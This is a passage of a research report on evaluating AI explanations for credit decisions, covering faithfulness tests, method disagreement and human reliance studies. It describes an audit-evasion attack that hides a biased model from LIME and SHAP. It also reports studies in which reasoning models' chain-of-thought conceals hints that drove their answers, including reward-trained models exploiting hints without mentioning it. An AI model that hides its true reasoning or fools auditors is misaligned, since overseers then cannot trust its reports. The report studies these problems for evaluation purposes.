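| ½ and ½ (Shapley) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |

Each column has a different winner, so a provider that can choose the disturbances can also choose which explanation method comes out best.

Faithfulness correlation is a looser version of the same idea. The tester picks random groups of inputs, all of the same size, and sets each group to baseline values. The tester then calculates the correlation, across groups, between the drop in score and the sum of the group's attributions. Correlation ignores scale, so attributions ten times too large get the same result. It also can't be calculated if every drop is the same. This happens for the arrears-or-debt rule with groups of one input, where every drop is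 0.

### Retraining after removal

"Remove and Retrain", or ROAR, avoids testing a model on forms unlike those it was trained on. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes it as retraining the model with and without the inputs that an explanation marks as most important. The tester needs the training data and explanations for it, and compares how well the two retrained models perform. If the model trained without those inputs performs much worse, that counts in the explanation's favour.

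The drawback is that the retrained model did not make the original decision. If the lender removes debts from the data, the new model may get much the same information from income and loan size and perform almost as well. The test would then make debts look unimportant, even if the original model relied on them. Krishna and colleagues also point out that many people who use explanations have no access to the underlying model, which rules out the test for most outside auditors.

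### Small changes to the input

Similar applicants should often get similar explanations. To test this, the tester makes many slightly altered copies of an application, explains each one and records the largest difference from the original explanation:

Max-sensitivity = largest value of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

Lower max-sensitivity means a steadier explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses max-sensitivity to measure robustness and infidelity to measure faithfulness. Keeping the two measures separate is sensible because a program that returned the same attributions for every applicant would have a perfect max-sensitivity of 0 but be useless. A faithful explanation also sometimes has to change abruptly. Decision trees split applicants at exact values, so an extra €1 of debt can send an applicant down a different branch, where other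 inputs determine her score.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations depend on the model at all, using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a neural network's answer. The tester first uses an explanation method to make a map for a trained network and an image. The tester then replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, makes a new map at each stage, and measures how similar the new maps are to the original. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that still looks the same cannot depend on that learning.

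In another version of the test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks until these reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Maps from a network trained on real labels should look clearly different from maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

Plain gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each pixel, and GradCAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when the researchers randomised the whole network. Results for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, but a rank correlation that took account of positive and negative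 signs fell to zero almost immediately. A simple edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures much like some of the saliency maps, so a map that looks convincing is poor evidence of faithfulness.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) narrowed these findings. It found that the results depend on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Researchers still use the original test, for example to check a new image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Failure on the task at hand is a reason to doubt a method, but passing shows only that its maps depend on the model's weights, so they may still highlight the wrong things.

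The lender's trees have no layers of weights to randomise, but the lender could use the label version of the test by shuffling the records of who repaid, retraining the model and running the explanation program again. If the program still cited debts as often and as strongly as before, its explanations would not reflect what the model had learned about debts.

### Models with a known answer

Testers can also build a model whose workings they know and check whether an explanation method recovers them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* trained models on images containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, to respond to only one of them. A correct saliency map should highlight that object and ignore the others. XAI-Units applies the same idea as unit tests, the small checks programmers run on individual pieces of code. Each test measures how closely the explanation of a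 built model matches the known answer.

If a method fails on a simple model built for testing, there is little reason to trust it on a complicated one. Success is less informative, because real models are larger and combine inputs in more complicated ways. Even when a model is completely known, it is not always clear which attribution is correct. The arrears-or-debt rule, for example, has three defensible explanations, so the benchmark's designer has to choose one as the right answer.

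### Whether the measures agree

Faithfulness measures often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found only weak correlations between several popular measures. The explanation method that ranked best on one measure often ranked worst on another, and some results depended strongly on settings that the measures' inventors had not documented. The paper advises testers to use several measures and report where they disagree.

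One possible reason is that the measures are noisy estimates of the same quantity. MetaQuantus, a 2023 tool from the developers of the explanation-measure library Quantus, tests for this kind of weakness by checking whether a measure's results stay steady under trivial disturbances and change under disruptive ones. A measure that fails either check is a poor candidate for a standard.

Shanklin and colleagues instead attribute most of the disagreement between measures to differences in what they test. They rewrote eight measures in a common form and found that the measures differ in which altered inputs they use, what they count as a good response from the model, and how they combine the results. They also proved that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, this is because an explanation such as "arrears"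 can mean that the refusal depended on arrears, or that arrears alone were enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second.

The arrears-or-debt rule supports their view, because the measures disagree there even though nothing is noisy. Averaging several measures would therefore not bring a tester closer to the truth. However, the proof shows only that such reversals can happen, and the paper does not measure how often they occur in real credit models. Because the measures can disagree, a standard's requirement that "the explanation shall be faithful" cannot be verified as written. The drafters would have to state what the explanation claims and specify the measure, the replacement values and the kinds of disturbance.

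Without an accepted measure, some comparisons of explanation methods rely on opinion. When Sovrano and colleagues scored methods against the AI Act, they gave SHAP 5 out of 5 and LIME 2 out of 5 on two aspects of faithfulness. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers revised them after consulting the literature. They say the scores do not prove legal compliance, and a provider could not use them as test results for its own system.

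### Disagreement between explanation methods

Krishna and colleagues studied how often explanation methods contradict each other. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where, according to one method, a past bankruptcy had made refusal more likely, while according to another it had made refusal less likely.

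The interviews led to six measures of agreement between explanations. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. If SHAP lists missed payments and debts as the top two reasons for a refusal and LIME lists debts and income, feature agreement is 0.5. Stricter versions count a shared input only if its rank, its sign or both also match.

They then applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. On criminal-justice data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement tended to be stronger on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each. On news texts, most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top-ranked words the same rank. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over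 image regions, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, another gradient method, had a correlation of only 0.001 over pixels.

In a follow-up study, practitioners looked at conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A lender with conflicting explanations could pick whichever is easiest to defend.

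These figures date from 2022, and four of the six methods need gradients, which decision trees do not have. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. A lender might then face fewer questions about conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The 2026 work on measures also suggests that some disagreement should remain, because explanations from different methods are different claims about the model.

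### Explanations that hide a biased model

LIME and SHAP both explain a model by running it on altered applications, many of which look unlike any real one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest provider could exploit this. They trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones, then used it to send real records to a biased model and artificial-looking ones to a harmless model. The combined system discriminated against real people, but the explanations were based mostly on the harmless model.

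On German Credit, the biased model decided only by gender, while the harmless model used only the size of loan repayments relative to income. After the attack, LIME ranked repayments as the most important input for 91 per cent of test applicants, and SHAP no longer ranked gender first for 85 per cent. On two other datasets, where the hidden models decided by race, the attack worked against LIME in every case. It was somewhat less effective against SHAP when the harmless model used two inputs, but SHAP still no longer ranked race first in 67 per cent of cases on one dataset and 71 per cent on the other.

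The version of the attack built to fool SHAP matched the biased model's decisions for only 80 per cent of the German Credit applicants. Systems designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a provider has to know or guess which program the auditor will use. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack, but a provider that knows about a defence can try to design around it.

An auditor could expose a model as crude as this one without any explanation program, by comparing refusal rates for men and women in the lender's past decisions. Subtler discrimination is harder to find that way, because groups can also differ in income or debts. It would also help to run tests on real applicants' records as far as possible, and to withhold the choice of explanation method from the provider until the audit.

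### What attributions cannot reveal

Even if the provider is honest, an attribution may not show what an applicant cares about most, which is whether the score would fall if she reduced her debts. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large family of methods cannot guarantee an answer. The theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Second, if a model adds together a separate function of each input, each input's attribution must depend only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

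To use an attribution, a person applies some test to it, for example "if the number for debts is positive, conclude that more debt raises the score". Call the test's worst-case success rate on models where this is true its sensitivity, and the rate on models where it is false its specificity. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof relies on the fact that these methods also take in the model's behaviour far from the applicant. For any behaviour close to her application, it is possible to construct a model that behaves that way there and is bent elsewhere until the attribution for debts takes any chosen value. Two models can therefore give her the same attribution when more debt raises the score in one and lowers it in the other.

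This is a worst case, and the methods might do better on a trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They checked whether attributions showed both which way to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. All the methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly.

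Their way out is to run the model many times. Suppose its output cannot change faster than a known rate L. To find out whether a change of up to δ in one input can move the output by ε or more, the tester tries n random values. The chance of detecting such an effect is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an effect of 1 per cent and a change of 5 per cent, five runs give a 92 per cent chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when inputs can act together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a chance above 90 per cent.

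Neither result applies exactly to the lender's trees. The theorem assumes that the model can represent continuous functions made of straight pieces, but trees produce steps, which also break the limit L on how fast the score can change. Steps do make it easier to check the effect of a single input, such as debt. If every other input stays fixed, the score can change only at the debt values where some tree splits. The provider can read those values from the file, run the model once in each interval between them and get the exact effect of debt on this applicant's score.

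A counterfactual letter is also much easier to verify than a list of attributions, because one run of the model tests its claim about lower debts. The letter may still leave out other changes that would have helped, so a full check needs more runs. The auditor should make sure the altered application looks realistic, in case the provider has built in a detector like the one Slack and colleagues used.

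### Correlated inputs and retrained models

When lenders retrain their models as new loans come in, the main reason for the same refusal can change. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that this is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose salary and bonus rise and fall together, and of two equally good models, one relies more on salary and the other more on bonus. A faithful ranking puts salary first for one model and bonus first for the other, so no ranking can be both faithful and stable (the same for both models) unless it allows ties.

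Researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications in which five of the eight inputs were correlated kinds of income, then trained 25 models. For 43.2 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants they examined, the top reason for refusal depended on the model used. In a separate survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had at least one pair of correlated inputs that swapped ranks in more than a tenth of retrained models.

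The order of correlated inputs is unstable only if they are also about equally important. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in 32,581 real loans from the US platform Lending Club, even though age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. In another simulation, income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but changed places only 8 per cent of the time. A lender therefore has to test its own model. Caraker and colleagues suggest first checking a single model for correlated inputs that its trees use about equally often. If there are any, the lender trains five models with different random seeds to confirm that the order of those inputs is unstable.

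The proposed remedy is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 models and report ties where inputs are interchangeable. In the loan simulation, this made the top reason completely stable. On German Credit, it reduced the rate at which one pair changed places from 40 per cent to zero. However, a single model refused the applicant, so a lender that sent her reasons averaged over 25 models might not be explaining the procedure "actually applied" to her. The lender could avoid this mismatch by also basing its loan decisions on the average of the 25 models' scores, since the Shapley values of an averaged score are the averages of the individual models' Shapley values.

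### Inherently interpretable models

Another option is to use a model that people can read instead of an opaque one, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules or a scorecard. ISO/IEC call this property intrinsic interpretability. According to Slack and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations are unreliable because they need not match the model's original computation. In the title of her 2019 article, she urges developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

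For instance, the lender might use a scorecard that gives 2 points for each missed payment, 3 points if debts exceed three months' income and 1 point for less than two years in the current job, and refuses anyone with 6 points or more. The applicant who earns €2,400 a month, owes €9,000 and has missed two payments gets 7 points if she has been in her job for at least two years. Her letter can show the whole calculation, so she can see that reducing her debts to €7,200 would bring her down to 4 points and get her the loan. An auditor only has to check that the letter copies the points correctly and that the lender's software really uses this scorecard.

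This removes the need for a substitute measure, which is a strong argument because the substitutes conflict. But a model of a readable type can still be unreadable in practice, like the lender's several hundred trees. The ISO/IEC draft also notes that a structure with millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. Trials with users are needed to find out whether loan officers understand a given scorecard.

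Using a simpler model may also reduce accuracy. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler ones. How much accuracy a lender would lose depends on its data. It can measure the loss by training a scorecard and a large model on the same past loans and comparing their errors on later ones. If the difference is small, the lender has little reason to use the opaque model.

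Some of the earlier problems remain even with a readable model. The arrears-or-debt rule is very simple, but the lender would still have to decide how to report two reasons when either was enough. Caraker and colleagues point out that lasso, a common way of fitting a short linear formula, tends to give all the weight to one of two closely correlated inputs. Retraining can reverse the choice. Each version of the formula would be faithful, but an applicant whose finances hadn't changed could be refused twice and given different reasons. A readable formula can also discriminate, because an apparently neutral input can stand in for ethnicity, and an auditor needs data about the applicants to discover that.

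## Testing whether people understand and use the explanation well

An explanation can match the model exactly and still mislead its reader. Suppose the lender's program reruns the model at every level of debt where a tree splits, and gives the loan officer sixty lines of exact scores for one applicant. The officer has four minutes for the file. She reads "€4,500: 8 per cent" and concludes that the lender accepts anyone who owes €4,500 or less. Every line was correct, but only for this applicant, so she will probably misjudge the next one.

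Faithfulness measures cannot detect a reader's mistake, because they only compare an explanation with a model. But whether a system meets the oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act depends on what readers do, so a tester has to give people explanations and record how they use them.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides tests into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

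In an application-grounded test, real users do their real task, so loan officers would decide on loan files. This test costs the most, because the lender has to take trained staff away from their work and design the experiment carefully. It gives the strongest evidence, because it directly tests whether the explanation serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using human-written explanations as a baseline, which here could be a senior officer's note on the same file.

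A human-grounded test gives lay people a simplified task. The lender might recruit 300 people online, show them explanations and ask them to guess whether the model refuses each applicant. This is cheaper than testing loan officers and suits general questions, such as which explanation format people understand fastest, but it cannot show that loan officers would make better decisions.

A functionally-grounded test involves no people and measures a proxy, such as the number of rules in a scorecard. It is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but it is evidence of understanding only if earlier experiments with people have linked the proxy to how well they understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed how to choose proxies for each application as an open problem.

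Researchers are also trying out AI models as substitutes for human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses them to repeat earlier experiments on how people rely on advice. On one of the two tasks, the models were so accurate without advice that, unlike the people they replaced, they had little reason to rely on it.

### Five outcomes to measure

- To measure simulatability, a tester asks people to predict the model's output from the explanation, or to say what would have to change for the output to be different.
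- Error detection is the share of the model's wrong outputs that people notice.
- Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. It takes two figures to measure, because an officer who accepts everything gets a perfect result on right advice and zero on wrong advice.
- Decision quality is how good the final decisions are. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation's practical value as people's average accuracy with it minus their average accuracy without it.
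- Satisfaction is what people report about their understanding, their trust or the explanation's usefulness.

Good results on one outcome do not guarantee good results on another. For example, an officer may correctly predict every score a scorecard gives without noticing that it overstates the risk of young applicants. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly distinguishes predicting what a model will do from judging whether a given answer is correct, which is the decision users face.

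### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested several of these outcomes together in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output, and the formula used either two features of the apartment or eight. All versions made the same predictions on ordinary apartments, so any difference in participants' behaviour there came from how the researchers presented the model.

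The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. The researchers chose this sample size to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far people departed from the model's prediction. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by following the model exactly.

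The study also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole US, gave the same result.

This is probably because the formula distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual almost eliminated the difference between the groups. A standard that set a threshold only for simulatability would therefore have favoured the two-feature formula, even though showing people a formula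 made them worse at catching a serious error.

### Explanations and over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies favouring explanations had used AI systems more accurate than their users. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often raises their accuracy, even if they understand nothing. The 2020 study therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

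In one study, researchers recruited 1,626 people online, of whom about 100 in each group completed the main task. Participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people working alone were 82 per cent accurate and the AI was 84 per cent accurate. People reached 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. They tended to improve people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduce it when the AI was wrong, although one type helped people catch the AI's errors on book reviews.

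*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found a similar pattern in loan decisions. The 306 participants, most of whom had no background in machine learning, decided on ten applications, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard or a chat. In one version of the chat, a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answered their questions.

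| Group | Kept a correct decision against wrong advice | Switched to right advice after a wrong decision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| LLM chat | 11% | 48% | 63% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. Always following the AI would have given 70 per cent accuracy. An assessor who looked only at accuracy would have missed how rarely people who were shown explanations resisted wrong advice.

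Answers from language models can have the same effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with an LLM's answers. Adding supporting details raised agreement with right answers from 67 to 78 per cent, but also with wrong answers, from 78 to 83 per cent. Links to sources, without the details, reduced agreement with wrong answers to 68 per cent. The equivalent for a loan officer might be a link from the debt figure to the applicant's bank statement.

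Another option is for the explanation to give arguments both for and against the AI's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers to exam problems that they mostly could not solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong. Participants accepted about 53 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58 per cent when they also saw an explanation supporting it, and 47 per cent when they saw arguments for and against it. Each group had only 25 people, so these differences are uncertain.

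The choice of measure also affects the result. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was 47 per cent for people who saw no explanation and 44 per cent for those who saw the one-sided explanation. The one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers, but it raised their acceptance of right answers even more. A requirement to "reduce false trust" could therefore be met by an explanation that leads people to accept more wrong answers.

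### When explanations help

Explanations sometimes improve decisions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people LSAT questions with AI advice that was right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer were 48.5 per cent accurate, while those who also saw an LLM's explanation reached 72.5 per cent. With explanations, people accepted more of the AI's right answers, and when the AI was wrong, they found the correct answer 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent without. Explanations brought no such gain on visual puzzles.

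This may be because a reader can check a verbal argument against the question. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld, who think explanations rarely help people outperform the AI because the explanations do not let people verify its answer. A loan officer cannot verify from an explanation that an applicant will default, but if it attributes the refusal to debts of €18,000, she can check that figure against the bank statements.

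Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, differ on the effect of explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments, mostly on decisions and mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

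Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to review 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People again did better with AI help than alone, and this time the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. The researchers call this result exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. The review also excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 result is probably the better guide for the lender's trees.

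### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

Questionnaires are much cheaper than measuring decisions, but people's ratings of the AI's help often don't match how accurately they decide. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, 70 per cent of people who saw the best-written explanations of beer reviews found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The gap was 16 percentage points for book reviews and 18 for LSAT questions. In all three tasks, the people who saw these explanations did not make significantly more accurate decisions than those who saw only the AI's confidence.

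People can also give higher ratings to explanations that help them less. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on eight loan applications with different kinds of explanation. Participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable, but these improved their accuracy, while explanations based on the importance of each input did not. A lender that chose its explanations by questionnaire might therefore reject the kind that helped most.

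High ratings can even be a warning sign. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who reported better understanding and more trust also tended to over-rely more on the AI. On visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that explanations raised people's confidence but left their accuracy unchanged. Ratings can still show whether people will put up with an explanation, or which parts confuse them.

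### A test for the lender's officers

The lender could test its explanations on its own loan officers. Similar trials have been registered in banking. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered for 2025, randomly assigned loan officers to different ways of setting AI thresholds, with the accuracy of their decisions as the main outcome. Su et al. (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial comparing officers who have an AI assistant with officers alone and the assistant alone.

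Repayment is a poor test of a single lending decision. If the model's 14 per cent estimate of default risk is right, about 86 of 100 such applicants would repay, so one repayment does not prove the estimate wrong. The lender also never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can avoid both problems by planting errors in cases where it knows the correct answer.

1. The lender chooses 40 applications that the model refuses. Thirty are refusals based on correct data. In the other ten, the lender has altered one input, for example by counting a debt twice. The applicant's documents still show the true figure, which would have given a score of 10 per cent or below.
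2. It assigns officers at random to two groups. Both see the file, the score and the model's general accuracy. One group also sees an explanation listing each input that could on its own bring the score to 10 per cent, and the value it would need.
3. Officers accept or overrule each refusal under their usual time limits. They know that the model can be wrong, but not how often.
4. The main outcome is the share of the ten planted errors that officers overrule. The lender also records how many of the thirty sound refusals they accept, because an officer who overruled everything would catch every error.

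To work out how many officers it needs, the lender first decides what size of improvement matters. Suppose officers catch 50 per cent of errors without the explanation, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 65 per cent. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, the number of judgements needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

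where p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.65. This gives 167 judgements per group. As each officer judges ten errors, 17 officers per group might seem enough. But a careful officer tends to catch many errors and a careless one few, so ten judgements from one person provide less information than one judgement each from ten people. The lender therefore multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each officer judges and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same officer. If ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8 and the test needs 47 officers per group, or 94 in total. A small pilot would show whether 0.2 is realistic.

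Detecting a rise from 50 to only 55 per cent would take 876 officers, more than many lenders employ. Each officer could instead judge half the files with explanations and half without, which usually requires fewer people. But officers may learn from the explanations what to look for and then do better on the files without them. The experiments by Cohen and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues had 20 or 25 people per group, and each person judged four wrong answers. The resulting 80 or 100 judgements per group were too few to detect a 15-point difference reliably.

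Incentives can also affect whether people look at an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acting as loan officers made decisions about real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they wanted the AI's predictions but avoided explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. The lender's test shows the explanation automatically, so it may overstate the benefit if officers have to click to see it at work.

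The test covers only wrongful refusals caused by bad data. To cover faults that a model learns from past loans, the lender would have to train a version with a known fault. Applicants need a separate test because they have different information and a different purpose. In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes an online experiment it ran on whether explanations help consumers judge if a credit decision is wrong.

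### How far a result carries over

A good result for these officers does not show that new recruits or another bank's staff would benefit. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited through online task platforms gained less from AI than other participants, so results from lay people may not predict how professionals would do.

Changes to the screen can matter just as much. In the apartment experiments, people corrected more mistakes when they made their own estimates first. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people using the LLM chat resisted wrong advice much less often than people using the dashboard, even though both drew on the same explanation methods.

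A retrained model may also make different errors, which officers may find harder to spot. Errors are probably much rarer at work than in the test, where one refusal in four is wrong, so officers may become less watchful over the months. A test report should therefore state which users, screen, model version and kinds of error it covers, and which changes would require a new test.

A result this narrow can still be useful to a regulator. Established usability testing has similar limits. For example, the maker of an infusion pump watches nurses set doses in a simulated ward. The test involves few nurses, one version of the pump and no real patients. Regulators can still use the results to judge whether the intended users can operate that pump safely, and a major redesign calls for new testing. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise compare their application-grounded tests with established practice in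 research on how people use computers.

Small usability tests work because they are meant to find problems, not to estimate a difference between groups. If one officer in five would misread "€4,500: 8 per cent" as a general rule, the chance that a test of 15 officers includes at least one who does is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96 per cent. The lender can then reword the line and test it again.

Over-reliance is harder to observe this way. When an officer accepts a wrong score, nobody can tell from watching her whether she would have accepted it without the explanation, so the lender needs a comparison group. The lender could first test the explanation on 15 officers and fix whatever they misread before running the full trial with 94.

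## Explanations given by language models

Suppose the lender replaces its decision trees with a language model. The model receives the applicant's form, her bank statements and a letter about a career break, and writes a page recommending refusal. It produces the page one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it.

Requirements and tests written for classifiers, which turn a fixed list of inputs into a score or category, are poorly suited to this system. A deletion test measures how a score changes when an input is removed, but the page has no score. Removing the applicant's debts would also mean rewriting three documents, because they appear on the form, in the statements and in the letter. Nor is the list of inputs fixed, since the next applicant may attach a kind of document nobody expected.

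A language model can also write its own explanation. If the lender asks it why it recommended refusal, the model generates new text, which need not match what produced the recommendation. Forwarding this reply to the applicant, though easy, may therefore not meet Article 86 of the AI Act.

### Three sources of explanation

An explanation of a language model's answer can be a reason the model states afterwards, reasoning text it writes before answering (often called a chain of thought), or researchers' analysis of its internal workings.

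A language model's explanation of its answer can contradict what happened inside the network. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network looked up a remembered result for numbers near 36 and 60 while another worked on the sum. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. This explanation is a justification for the answer, because column addition does give 95, but it is not the rationale, because the model did not use that method.

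Reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is more likely to be the actual rationale than an explanation written afterward, because the model can use the text in producing the answer. On hard problems, the model may be unable to reach the answer without writing out the steps. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for calling such text faithful. Changing a step should be able to change the answer, the answer should depend on the stated reasoning, the text should include every critical cause of the answer, and the steps should be sound. The text does not have to describe every internal computation.

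*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested the first of these conditions on 16 leading models by removing steps from their reasoning. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary for the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by reward), needed 74 to 88 per cent of its steps on five tasks but only 24 per cent on medical questions. A lender therefore cannot assume that a good result on mathematics also holds for loan decisions.

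Removing steps is an imperfect test of whether a model used them. If the model can reach the same answer another way, a step it used may look unnecessary. Removing a step may also create an unrealistic input, as in a deletion test, and that alone may change the answer.

### The hint experiment

The best-known test of reasoning text plants an influence and checks whether the text mentions it.

1. The tester gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
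2. The tester asks the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. The tester keeps only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, since in those cases the hint probably caused the change.
4. A person or another language model reads the reasoning text in those cases and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

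The faithfulness rate is the number of cases in which the text acknowledges the hint, divided by the number in which the hint changed the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used this design. It added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, two sets of academic exam questions, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning text mentioned the exploit less than 2 per cent of the time.

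Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, including several released around the start of 2026. Five of the six kinds of hint added text to the question, and these changed the answer in 10,276 cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall faithfulness rate was 69.7 per cent, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference, as two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56 and 81 per cent.

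A second method judged the same texts by first searching for telltale words, such as "professor", and then sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. Its overall rate was 82.6 per cent, and the two methods differed most on hints that applied social pressure.

| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
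| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
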